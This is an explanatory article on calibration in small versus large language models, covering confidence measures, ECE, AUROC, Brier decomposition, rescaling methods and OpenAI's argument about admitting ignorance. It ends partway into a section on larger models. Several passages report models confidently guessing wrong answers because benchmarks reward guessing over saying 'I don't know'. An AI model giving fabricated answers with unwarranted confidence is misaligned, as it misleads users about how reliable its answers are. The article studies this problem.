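# Is a smaller language model easier or harder to calibrate?

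## What does it mean for a language model to be calibrated?

A forecaster is calibrated when their confidence matches how often their forecasts come true. If a weather service gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. Researchers hold large language models to the same standard. A language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). It usually answers a factual question whether or not it learned the fact in training. If it is calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

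Calibration matters because a language model's false answers tend to read just like its true ones. Users can tell which answers to check if each comes with a trustworthy confidence estimate. This matters most for small models, which people run on laptops, phones and private servers, and which store the fewest facts. OpenAI researchers argued in September 2025 that it can be easier for a small model to detect the limits of its knowledge, but much of the measured evidence suggests the opposite. Some of that disagreement is over the meaning of "calibrated", which can mean that a model's confidence is right on average or that the model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A model can have either property without the other.

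### What a model's size is

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models ranging from 0.6 billion parameters (0.6B) to 671B. "Small" has no fixed boundary, but about 15B is a reasonable upper limit. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) covers models from 0.5B to 14B. People also call a model small when there is a larger model in the same family.

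Model size is harder to compare when models are mixtures of experts, as many recent ones are, because these send each token through only a fraction of their parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8B parameters for the larger model and 20.9B for the smaller, of which only 5.1B and 3.6B are active on any one token. The larger model therefore has more than five times as many parameters in total, but only about 1.4 times as many active ones.

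Factual knowledge seems to depend on a model's total parameter count rather than its active count. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that factual recall rose linearly with the logarithm of parameter count across 16 conventional models from 1B to 405B (R² = 0.79). The linear relationship still held (R² = 0.71) after mixture-of-experts models were added at their total size. Llama models recalled more than their size predicted, while Gemma and Qwen models recalled less.

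Limited storage is a physical reason for the trend. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) collects estimates that a model stores between 2 and 4 bits of knowledge per parameter, which gives a 1B model room for 250 to 500 megabytes. It also cites an estimate that memorizing all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters. A small model will therefore inevitably lack a lot of knowledge. Whether its confidence reflects that ignorance is a separate question, and the answer depends on how one measures confidence.

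### Four ways to read a model's confidence

**Token probabilities.** At every step a model assigns a probability to each token it might produce next. For an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens to a question $x$, Tao and colleagues take the geometric mean of those probabilities as the confidence:

$$c = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big)$$

Averaging over tokens stops long answers from looking doubtful merely because they multiply many numbers below one. But the result still measures the probability of a particular wording. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, point out that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, so a model may give that answer a high probability overall but split it among several phrasings. They avoided this problem with multiple-choice questions, where each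 option is a single letter. For open questions, they showed the model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and measured the probability of the token for "True". *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) used the same method on arithmetic, for example by measuring the probability of "True" after the question 952 − 55 and the answer 897.

Researchers can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100. This requires only a text interface, so it works with commercial models that do not expose token probabilities. In a variant, a second model reads the answer and scores hedges such as "probably" and "might".

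**Agreement among samples.** Most models can answer the same question several times with some randomness. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, draw $K$ answers $a_1,\dots,a_K$, take the most common one, $\hat a$, and use its share of the vote:

$$c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_i=\hat a]$$

Confidence measured by the agreement among ten sampled answers can only change in steps of ten percentage points, and measuring it takes ten times as much computation as generating one answer. A model that makes the same mistake every time will also get a high confidence score.

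A model's choice to answer or say "I don't know" indicates only whether its confidence is above or below some threshold. That threshold depends on how heavily the model's training or instructions penalize wrong answers.

All four are supposed to measure the same thing, but they often disagree. The model generates the stated percentage token by token, like any other text, and nothing forces it to match the probabilities behind the answer. Kumaran (2026) tested this gap in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told what would follow. Later it saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it or to say "I don't know". Kumaran then measured how well each confidence signal had predicted whether the answer was right and whether the model would commit to it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance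 and 1 is perfect.

Token probabilities scored 0.62 to 0.80 at predicting correctness across four models and two question sets, while numeric stated confidence scored only 0.51 to 0.68. But stated confidence typically predicted the model's later choice much better than it predicted correctness, with a median difference of 0.20, compared with 0.02 for token probabilities. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready the model is to commit. The smallest model in the study had 27B parameters, so the finding may not apply unchanged to small models.

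Models can also answer questions when their stated confidence implies that they should decline. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models in the prompt that they would lose anywhere from 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer, and the models still answered almost everything. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano gave an average confidence of 51%. At penalties of ten points or more, its decisions matched what its stated confidence implied on only 19% of questions. This is compatible with Kumaran's result, because stated confidence can predict which answers a model will abandon even if the number it abandons hardly changes with the penalty. A claim that a model is well calibrated therefore means little unless we know which signal the researchers used.

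### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model must answer all $N$ questions in a set. Answer $i$ has confidence $c_i$ and outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average of the outcomes is the model's forced accuracy, $a$. Perfect calibration means that for every confidence level $p$,

$$P(y=1 \mid c=p)=p.$$

With a finite set of questions, few answers may share exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by their size:

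$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\text{acc}(b)$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}(b)$ is their mean confidence. An ECE of zero is perfect. Papers choose their bins differently. Tao and colleagues use ten, while Kadavath and colleagues also use ten but put equal numbers of answers in each. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) illustrates that the same forecasts can get quite different scores under different binning, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

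ECE leaves out whether the model gives its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. That is discrimination, and the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Despite the name it has a simple meaning: pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence. With $R$ the set of right answers and $W$ the set of wrong ones,

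$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{|R|\,|W|}\sum_{i\in R}\sum_{j\in W}s_{ij},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if $c_i>c_j$, ½ if the two are equal and 0 otherwise, the treatment of ties that *SanSi* (2026) spells out. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

AUROC uses only the order of the confidences, so it can be high even when their values are far from accurate. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives the example of a model whose confidence never exceeds 0.001 over 10,000 answers. The model can still have a perfect AUROC, although anyone who took its confidences literally would reject every answer.

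The opposite case, perfect calibration with no discrimination, is more important for small models. A forecaster who knows only the overall success rate $a$ can state it as the confidence for every answer. All the answers then land in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both $a$, so ECE is 0. Every pair of answers is tied in confidence, so AUROC is 0.5.

*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly expected calibration error (ECE) can mislead. For a model that is right half the time, an estimator that assigns 75% confidence to every right answer and 25% to every wrong one separates them perfectly, but its ECE is 0.25. Assigning 50% to every answer gives a better ECE of 0, even though it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

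The problem is hard to fix by changing the formula. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove that under the existing calibration measures they consider, replacing a set of forecasts with their average never raises the measured error, whatever the outcomes. In their example, the events' true chances are scattered between one third and two thirds. Someone who reports each true chance gets an unbinned ECE of at least one third, because every forecast is unique and is compared with a single yes-or-no outcome, but someone who always reports 50% gets an error that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. They construct a new measure that removes the incentive to misreport, but the language-model studies overwhelmingly use ECE.

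The two properties are also only weakly related in real models. Tao and colleagues found a low correlation between ECE and AUROC across their 80 models, and it was close to zero when they read confidence from hedging language.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score rewards both properties at once. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

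$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

A standard decomposition, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) credits to Murphy in 1973 and applies to language models' self-reports, shows how the two enter. The derivation is short, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets it out in full. Suppose the model uses only the confidence values $p_1,\dots,p_K$. Let $w_k$ be the share of answers at $p_k$, and $q_k$ the share of those answers that are right. An answer at $p_k$ contributes $(1-p_k)^2$ if it is right and $p_k^2$ if it is wrong, so the average contribution of the group is

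$$q_k(1-p_k)^2+(1-q_k)p_k^2=(p_k-q_k)^2+q_k(1-q_k).$$

Since the group accuracies average out to $a$, the last term, summed over groups, equals $a(1-a)$ minus the variance of the group accuracies. Hence

$$\text{Brier}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}.$$

Reliability, $\sum_k w_k(p_k-q_k)^2$, is a squared cousin of ECE and measures miscalibration, so despite its name a low value is good. Resolution is the variance of the group accuracies, $\sum_k w_k(q_k-a)^2$. It measures how far the model's confidence sorts questions into groups with different success rates, and it is zero for anyone who always gives the same number. Uncertainty is $a(1-a)$ and depends only on forced accuracy. (When researchers lump nearby confidence values into bins, the identity holds only approximately.)

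The constant forecaster's Brier score is therefore exactly $a(1-a)$, which is a useful baseline. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on EntityQuestions, a factual test on which it was right 27% of the time. The model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.81, but the confidence levels were far from its actual accuracy, with an ECE of 0.53. Its Brier score was 0.455, worse than the score of about 0.196 it would have received by always stating 27%.

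Xi and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to predict correctness from the model's internal activations just before it gave its answer. On the same answers the probe reached an AUROC of 0.91, an ECE of 0.014 and a Brier score of 0.097. (The comparison is slightly rough, because about a tenth of the answers came without a usable stated confidence.)

### A thousand questions

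Suppose three versions of a small model must each answer all of the same 1,000 factual questions. They give the same answers, 100 of which are right, and differ only in their confidence.

Version A assigns 10% confidence to every answer. Version B singles out 100 questions and gets 80 of them right, and it gets 20 of the remaining 900 right. It assigns 80% confidence to its answers in the first group and 2.2% to the rest. Version C assigns 90% confidence to every answer.

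A large model answers 500 of the 1,000 questions correctly. It gives 90% confidence to its answers on 500 questions, of which 450 are right, and 10% confidence to its answers on the other 500, of which 50 are right.

| | Forced accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, version A | 10% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Small, version B | 10% | 0 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.054 | 0.09 | 0.036 |
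| Small, version C | 10% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Large | 50% | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Version B's AUROC is 0.89. A random right answer comes from the marked group with probability 0.8, and a random wrong answer comes from the unmarked group with probability 880/900, so the right answer ranks higher 78.2% of the time. Both come from the same group 21.3% of the time, and those ties count half.

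Kumaran found a real case very close to Version C. On one benchmark, more than 98% of the confidence ratings from Gemma 4 31B were exactly 100.

Version A and the large model have the same Brier score, 0.09, but they differ greatly in usefulness. With the large model, a user gets 500 answers of which nine in ten are right, and the others are flagged as doubtful. With Version A, the user can only accept all 1,000 answers, 90% of which are wrong, or reject them all. Version A scores well because it is nearly always wrong, so giving every answer low confidence is enough to keep its Brier score low. The large model has a higher uncertainty, 0.25, and reaches 0.09 by discriminating between right and wrong answers.

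Brier scores are therefore a poor way to compare models with different forced accuracy. It is fairer to compare the share of the uncertainty that each model's confidence resolves. That share is zero for version A and 60% for version B, which is close to the large model's 64% even though version B has learned a fifth as many of the answers. The arithmetic allows a small model to be version B, but only measurement can show whether real ones resemble A, B or C.

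Version A's perfect score also depends partly on the questions. If the same model got 40% right on an easier set, its fixed 10% confidence would be 30 points too low. A model that tends to give higher confidence on questions it gets right has some chance of adjusting to the easier set by itself.

### What rescaling can and cannot repair

If a model's confidence is too high, one remedy is to collect answers known to be right or wrong and use them to learn a correction, say from 90% to 60%. Researchers call this post-hoc calibration. The correction is a function $g$ that takes the raw confidence and returns a better-calibrated one.

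When $g$ is strictly increasing, $g(c_i)>g(c_j)$ exactly when $c_i>c_j$, so every comparison in the AUROC formula has the same result and AUROC does not change. Shen proves a slightly stronger result, that for any threshold on the new scale, some threshold on the old scale keeps exactly the same answers. A user who keeps the most confident 30% of answers will therefore get the same answers, with the same errors, before and after the correction.

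Suppose version B had given 95% confidence to its 100 marked questions and 85% to the rest. Its ECE would be 0.76 and its Brier score about 0.65, nearly as bad as version C's, but its AUROC would still be 0.89. Changing 95% to 80% and 85% to 2.2% would restore version B. Correcting version C in the same way changes 90% to 10%, which gives version A. No function of the confidence can turn version C into version B, because version C has the same confidence on every question and would still have a single confidence after the correction.

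The form of the correction matters too. The popular method of temperature scaling has a single adjustable number, $T$:

$$g(c)=\sigma\big(\text{logit}(c)/T\big),\qquad \text{logit}(c)=\log\frac{c}{1-c},\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Raising $T$ pulls every confidence towards 50% but never past it. Shen shows that if all the raw confidences are above one half and the accuracy $a$ is below it, the ECE left after temperature scaling must exceed $\tfrac12-a$. For version C, this means temperature scaling can't reduce the ECE below 0.4. Platt scaling, $g(c)=\sigma(\alpha\,\text{logit}(c)+\beta)$, adds a constant $\beta$ that can shift all the confidences down, including to below 50%.

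Shen's measurements on Gemma3-1B show both effects. On ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, the model was right 25.5% of the time and had an ECE of 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.262, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. Platt scaling left the AUROC at 0.516 because the fitted map was strictly increasing. It turned something like version C into something like version A.

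A third method, isotonic regression, fits a step function that never decreases but may give several raw values the same output. These ties can change AUROC. In Shen's experiments, isotonic regression reduced the number of distinct confidence levels from an average of 20 to about 5.

These corrections need labelled answers from the kind of question the model will face, because they transfer poorly to other kinds. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best temperature was 0.97 on ARC-Challenge, which is almost no correction, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. Improving AUROC requires information beyond the raw confidence score, such as the subject of the question, agreement among further sampled answers, or the internal activations that Xi and colleagues' probe uses.

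## Why might a model that knows less find it easier to admit ignorance?

The argument that a small model can find it easier to know its limits comes from a few sentences in OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (5 September 2025). OpenAI is answering the misconception that only larger models are intelligent enough to avoid hallucinations, which are confident false answers. If someone asks a question in Māori, a small model that knows no Māori can simply say "I don't know", but a model that knows some Māori has to work out how confident it is. OpenAI adds that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

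Taken literally, the claim that it "can be easier" for a small model to recognize what it doesn't know is modest. One example is enough to support it, and to refute the idea that only large models can avoid hallucinating. Someone choosing between a small model and a large one would need evidence for a much stronger claim, that small models usually find this easier.

For the point about computation, the post relies on a paper dated one day earlier. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, don't mention Māori, and none of their theorems has model size as a variable. Santosh Vempala, one of the four authors, presented the work in a talk that December, Vempala (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and he didn't bring up size either. So the step from the theory to small models has to be reconstructed. It seems to need four premises:

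1. A model can be calibrated without being accurate, and with much less computation.
2. Training makes small models at least as well calibrated as large ones.
3. A calibrated model that lacks an answer says so.
4. What small models lack is mostly like Māori: whole subjects, whose absence is easy to notice.

### Calibration without knowledge

Kalai and colleagues start from a set $\mathcal{X}$ of plausible texts, each of which is either valid (in $\mathcal{V}$) or an error (in $\mathcal{E}$). The training text follows a distribution $p$ that contains no errors. The model has its own distribution, $\hat p$, which training pushes towards $p$. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the texts to which the model gives a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, which is what each error would get if the errors shared all the probability equally. The paper's measure of miscalibration is

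$$\delta=\big|\hat p(\mathcal{A})-p(\mathcal{A})\big|.$$

So $\delta$ compares how much probability the model puts on its own likely responses with how much the training distribution puts on them. It makes this comparison at one threshold only. (When the texts are answers to questions, the threshold is one divided by the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.)

The measure appears in the paper's main theorem, which gives a lower bound on the probability that a model generates an error:

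$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta$$

Here $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the model's error rate at a different task, judging whether a text is valid. Half the test texts are training texts and half are random errors, and the model counts as judging a text valid if the text is in $\mathcal{A}$. A model that can't separate facts from plausible falsehoods has a large $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, and if its $\delta$ is also small, it must generate errors.

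Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can reach $\delta=0$ "without any knowledge of the language" by giving every plausible text the same probability, $1/|\mathcal{X}|$. There are more plausible texts than errors, so this probability is below the threshold and $\mathcal{A}$ is empty. Both distributions then put zero probability on $\mathcal{A}$. This case is the closest the paper comes to the Māori example.

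Vempala calls this kind of calibration "a weak form of accuracy" and notes that, more generally, any coarsening of the true distribution has it. A coarsening divides the texts into groups and spreads each group's total probability evenly over its members. The set $\mathcal{A}$ then consists of whole groups, and each group has the same total under the true and coarsened distributions, so $\delta$ is 0 however crude the groups are.

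The paper's encryption example shows that calibration can take far less computation than accuracy. Two people exchange messages using a secret key, and a model without the key gets prompts of the form "What is the decryption of $h$?" If the encryption is secure, no efficient algorithm can answer better than chance. Picking a message uniformly at random takes almost no computation, and a model that does this still has a calibration error of $\delta=0$. With a million possible messages, it is right about once in a million tries.

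So the premise about computation is true, but the gap it describes depends on the task rather than the model's size, because a large model can guess at random with as little computation as a small one. The random guesser also never declines to answer, and nearly every message it produces is wrong.

### Calibrated models still guess

By the paper's measure, a calibrated model that has no answer tends not to say "I don't know". Suppose the training text answers questions about people's birthdays and always gives a date. Each question has 364 wrong dates, ignoring leap years, so the threshold is 1/364. The table gives $\delta$ for four possible models.

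| Model | Model's probability on its likely responses | Training text's probability on them | $\delta$ | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows no birthdays, picks dates at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.7% |
| Knows no birthdays, always says "I don't know" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knows half, picks dates at random for the rest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 49.9% |
| Knows half, says "I don't know" to the rest | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

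In this example, an honest model's $\delta$ is the share of questions it declines. The small model in OpenAI's post can't answer any of the questions and declines them all, so it has the highest possible $\delta$ and is further from $\delta=0$ than the honest model that can answer half the birthday questions.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues accept the general point, noting that a language model that makes no errors must have a large $\delta$. In the version of their paper published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they go further and argue that models that have been through the later stages of training shouldn't hallucinate and therefore "should be poorly calibrated". A model therefore has to give up calibration, in the theorem's sense, to admit ignorance.

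Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't change this much. In a proof about arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues construct a learner that has $\delta=0$ at every threshold. It repeats the facts it has seen. On a question whose answer it hasn't seen, it says "I don't know" exactly as often as the training distribution does, and otherwise picks an answer at random. How often it declines such a question therefore depends on how often other people declined to answer it, not on the learner's own ignorance. The same would apply to a question in Māori. The text that follows one is usually more Māori, so training a model only to match text would do little to make it admit ignorance there.

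Perhaps the post means calibration in the ordinary sense, as measured by ECE. The paper notes that this is a stricter requirement than $\delta=0$, since ECE covers every level of confidence. But a low ECE doesn't make a model decline to answer either. An appendix describes a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence, so it has zero calibration error but always hallucinates.

Developers have to teach a model to say "I don't know" when its confidence is low. They do this in post-training, the stage after pretraining in which they use human feedback and other rewards to shape how the model responds. Vempala criticizes post-training because the usual tests treat "I don't know" as harshly as a wrong answer, so a model does better by guessing. A small model faces the same incentive as a large one, because it would still lose some right answers by declining, though fewer than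 a large model would.

### Does training favour small networks or large ones?

Pretraining minimizes the cross-entropy loss, $\mathcal{L}(\hat p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[-\log\hat p(x)]$, which is large when the model gives low probability to the text that actually occurs. Kalai and colleagues have a short argument for why this should make $\delta$ small. Multiply the probability of every text in $\mathcal{A}$ by a factor $s$, then rescale everything so that the probabilities still sum to one. The new loss is

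$$\mathcal{L}(s)=\mathcal{L}(1)-p(\mathcal{A})\log s+\log\big(s\,\hat p(\mathcal{A})+1-\hat p(\mathcal{A})\big),$$

and its derivative at $s=1$ is $\hat p(\mathcal{A})-p(\mathcal{A})$, which is $\delta$ apart from the sign. If $\delta$ isn't zero, some small change in $s$ lowers the loss, and training has an easy improvement left to make. Take a model that puts 90% on one date for each person and is right about half of them. Its $\delta$ is 0.4. With $s=1/9$ those dates fall to 50%, $\delta$ falls to zero, and the loss is as low as this adjustment can make it.

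The argument requires the class of models to be powerful enough to approximate the rescaling, as Kalai and colleagues state. If small models did not meet this condition, the theory would predict that they are worse calibrated.

A proper loss, such as cross-entropy or the Brier score, is one that a forecaster minimizes, on average, by reporting the true probability. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that minimizing a proper loss doesn't always produce a calibrated model, though many practitioners believe it does. The paper also works out the condition under which it does.

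Its counterexample is logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to data. Half of the data points belong to class 0 and are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half belong to class 1 and are spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true chance of class 1 is 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. No S-shaped curve can follow those steps, and the one with the lowest loss is badly miscalibrated. Logistic regression could be perfectly calibrated by always predicting 50%, but that would give a higher loss.

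What guarantees calibration is that nobody can lower the loss much by adjusting the finished predictions with a simple function. For the squared loss behind the Brier score, Błasiok and colleagues define the post-processing gap as the most that any such function could save, where the size of the adjustment may change no faster than the prediction itself. They prove that

$$\text{smCE}^2\le\text{post-processing gap},$$

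where smCE, the smooth calibration error, is a relative of ECE that doesn't depend on bins. If no simple adjustment can improve a model's Brier score by more than 0.0001, its smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

Logistic regression fails because it can't represent the adjustments that would help. A neural network can represent them with a few extra layers, so a network trained until the easy gains are gone should be well calibrated. The minimum capacity this requires is low. Even small language models have many layers, and I see nothing in the result that distinguishes a 1B model from a 100B one.

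The history of neural networks also suggests that calibration doesn't depend simply on size. Błasiok and colleagues recall that small early networks were well calibrated, much larger later image classifiers were not, and the newest models are well calibrated again. They attribute this to the training data. The poorly calibrated classifiers memorized small datasets, so a low training loss no longer meant a low loss on new images. Current models train on so much data that their training loss is nearly the same as their loss on new data.

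Theory does favour larger networks in one respect, calibration within groups. A model's confidence can be right on average while being 20 points too high on questions in Māori and 20 points too low on questions in English. Multicalibration rules this out by requiring confidence to match accuracy within every group of inputs that a given family of tests can pick out. In *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) consider the network with the lowest squared loss among all networks of $n$ nodes. They prove that it is calibrated to within $\sqrt{\alpha}$ on every group that a network of $k$ nodes can identify, for all but at most $(k+2)/\alpha$ values of $n$.

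The proof relies on the fact that if a network is miscalibrated on one of these groups, adding about $k$ nodes can correct the mistake and lower the loss by more than $\alpha$. The lowest achievable loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as networks grow, so adding about $k$ nodes can lower it by that much at only a limited number of sizes.

Suppose the groups are those that 1,000 nodes can identify and the tolerance is 0.01, so that $\alpha=0.0001$. Then at most about 10 million network sizes are exceptions. That is 1% of sizes among networks of up to a billion nodes. Among networks of up to 10 million nodes, every size could be an exception, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Larger networks therefore get a guarantee that covers subtler groups. A model that is calibrated within groups of different difficulty must give those groups different confidence, which is a form of discrimination.

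This result describes the best network of each size, and Błasiok and colleagues stress that it doesn't cover the algorithms people actually use to train networks. It also applies to yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a proposed answer is true, and not to generating whole answers. Still, it gives some support to the idea that training makes small models worse calibrated than large ones, rather than better.

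### When one number is nearly enough

A better argument for small models doesn't depend on this theory. A model that is almost always wrong can do nearly as well as possible by always stating its overall success rate $a$ as its confidence. This gives a Brier score of $a(1-a)$, which is close to zero when $a$ is small, and knowing which answers are right could lower the score by at most that amount.

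| Forced accuracy | Brier score from stating the success rate |
|---|---|
| 6% | 0.056 |
| 25% | 0.188 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.188 |
| 94% | 0.056 |

A model that gets 6% of its answers right can state 6% confidence every time and come within 0.056 of a perfect Brier score. If it gets half right and always states 50%, the gap is 0.25, and it can close that gap only by working out which of its answers are right. The 6% rate is also easier to estimate. After grading 200 answers, a developer knows it to within about 1.7 percentage points (one standard error), compared with about 3.5 for a 50% rate.

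Declining is also easier for the first model, because "I don't know" is the right response to 94% of the questions, compared with only half for the second. If answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence, a model that gives every answer 6% confidence should decline every question. As in the Māori example, it never has to judge one question against another.

Models that know a fair amount seem to have trouble judging when to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Under rules equivalent to losing three or nine points for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

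But the table is symmetrical. A model that is right 94% of the time can also state the same number for every question and be within 0.056 of a perfect score. The task is hardest for models that know about half of what people ask them, and gets easier as that share rises or falls. Making a model smaller therefore helps if its accuracy drops from 50% to 6%, but hurts if it drops from 94% to 50%.

The argument also holds only if the questions are roughly equal in difficulty. Suppose a small model gets 90% of questions about capital cities right and 6% of questions about obscure people, and a user asks equal numbers of both. Its overall accuracy is 48%, and stating 48% every time gives a Brier score of 0.25, about the worst possible for a model that always states its overall accuracy. Stating 90% for capitals and 6% for obscure people would lower the score to 0.073, but the model would have to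 recognize which kind of question it is facing, which is again the problem of discrimination.

### A missing language and a missing fact

In the Māori example, the model can easily recognize that it doesn't know the answer, because questions in an unknown language look unlike anything it can handle and all call for the same response. A model can likewise recognize a request to decrypt a message and decline without attempting it.

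Most of a small model's gaps are probably narrower than not knowing a language. If someone asks it in English when an obscure scientist was born, it will understand the question, know that the answer is a date, and know what dates look like. It may recognize the scientist's name and field, but it doesn't know the date. This makes it similar to the model that knows some Māori, which OpenAI says has the harder task.

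Partial knowledge of this kind is enough for a model to produce an answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600B parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. When asked for the title of his dissertation, three popular chatbots each gave a plausible but false title in machine learning or a related field. These were large models, so the failure isn't limited to small ones. But a small model has far more such gaps, because it can interpret nearly the same questions while storing many fewer of the answers.

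There is some evidence that familiarity can mislead a model. According to Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (2026), a popular explainer, Anthropic researchers found a circuit in one of the company's models that produces "I don't know" and is on by default. A signal that a name is familiar switches it off. That signal could fire even when the model recognized the name but didn't have the answer, and the model then made something up.

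If that is how models generally work, both sides of the argument are partly right. Total ignorance is easy to admit, because nothing switches the default off. The risk is that a model will guess when it recognizes a name but knows little about its owner. The effect of size then depends on whether smaller models lose names and facts together or lose the facts first. If they lose both together, a small model can easily admit ignorance, like a model that knows no Māori. If they lose the facts first, a small model recognizes more names it knows nothing else about, and has more occasions to guess. The second seems more likely, since a name usually appears in text more often than any single fact about its owner.

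Despite the objection, a small system can identify which questions it can't answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. It combines a calculator with a database of answers to fixed questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It could be tiny, and it works because it can look up whether a question is in the database. A neural network has no such list, so it has to estimate from its own activity whether it is recalling a fact or composing a likely one.

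### Evidence from less familiar languages

A direct test of OpenAI's example would take models of several sizes from one family, ask them questions in a language that only the larger ones have partly learned, and let them all decline to answer. *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2023) comes close to meeting some of these conditions. The researchers trained five multilingual models, with 110 million to 7 billion parameters, to answer questions in English. They then gave the models the same questions in English and eleven other languages.

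The five models were less accurate outside English, and their calibration worsened even more. On average, the share of wrong answers rose from about 33% in English to 56% in the other languages, while ECE rose from 0.073 to about 0.18. The models were right 38% of the time in Hindi, with an ECE of 0.21, and 51% of the time in Spanish, with an ECE of 0.14. Calibration was also worse in languages more distant from English.

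However, most of these pairings of model and language are like knowing some Māori. The average accuracies ran from 36% to 68%, the range in which a single number is least useful. The closest case to knowing no Māori was mBART, one of the five models, in Thai and Greek, which it had not seen in pretraining. Its calibration varied more in those two languages. The models also could not decline to answer. Each question came with a passage containing the answer, so the test measured reading more than memory.

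The study does support OpenAI on how little calibration requires. For mBERT, another of the five models, Yang and colleagues fitted a temperature correction on questions in seven languages. It cut the average ECE from 0.164 to 0.059 and left accuracy at 46.8%. A correction fitted on English alone did nearly as well, at 0.063. Extractive models like mBERT need two temperatures, one for the start of the answer and one for the end. Those two numbers removed most of the calibration error without teaching the model anything about the languages, but the researchers had to supply them.

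## Are larger models better calibrated as they come?

Studies usually find that larger language models are better calibrated than smaller ones when their confidence is left uncorrected. This counts against OpenAI's argument if that argument is about small models in general. But calibration error can shrink either because accuracy rises towards confidence or because confidence falls towards accuracy. Only a fall in confidence could show that the model is responding to gaps in its knowledge.

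### Early findings, 2020 to 2024

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) reported that a larger language model was better calibrated than a smaller one, the opposite of what had been found for image classifiers. It compared 3B and 11B versions of UnifiedQA, which is Google's T5 with further training on question answering. On a mixed set of multiple-choice tests, ECE was 0.095 for the 3B version and 0.067 for the 11B version. On a harder set, it was 0.222 for the 3B version and 0.175 for the 11B version. The larger version was also between four and five points more accurate on both sets. Neither version was well calibrated, however, since most of their confidences were close to 0 or 1.

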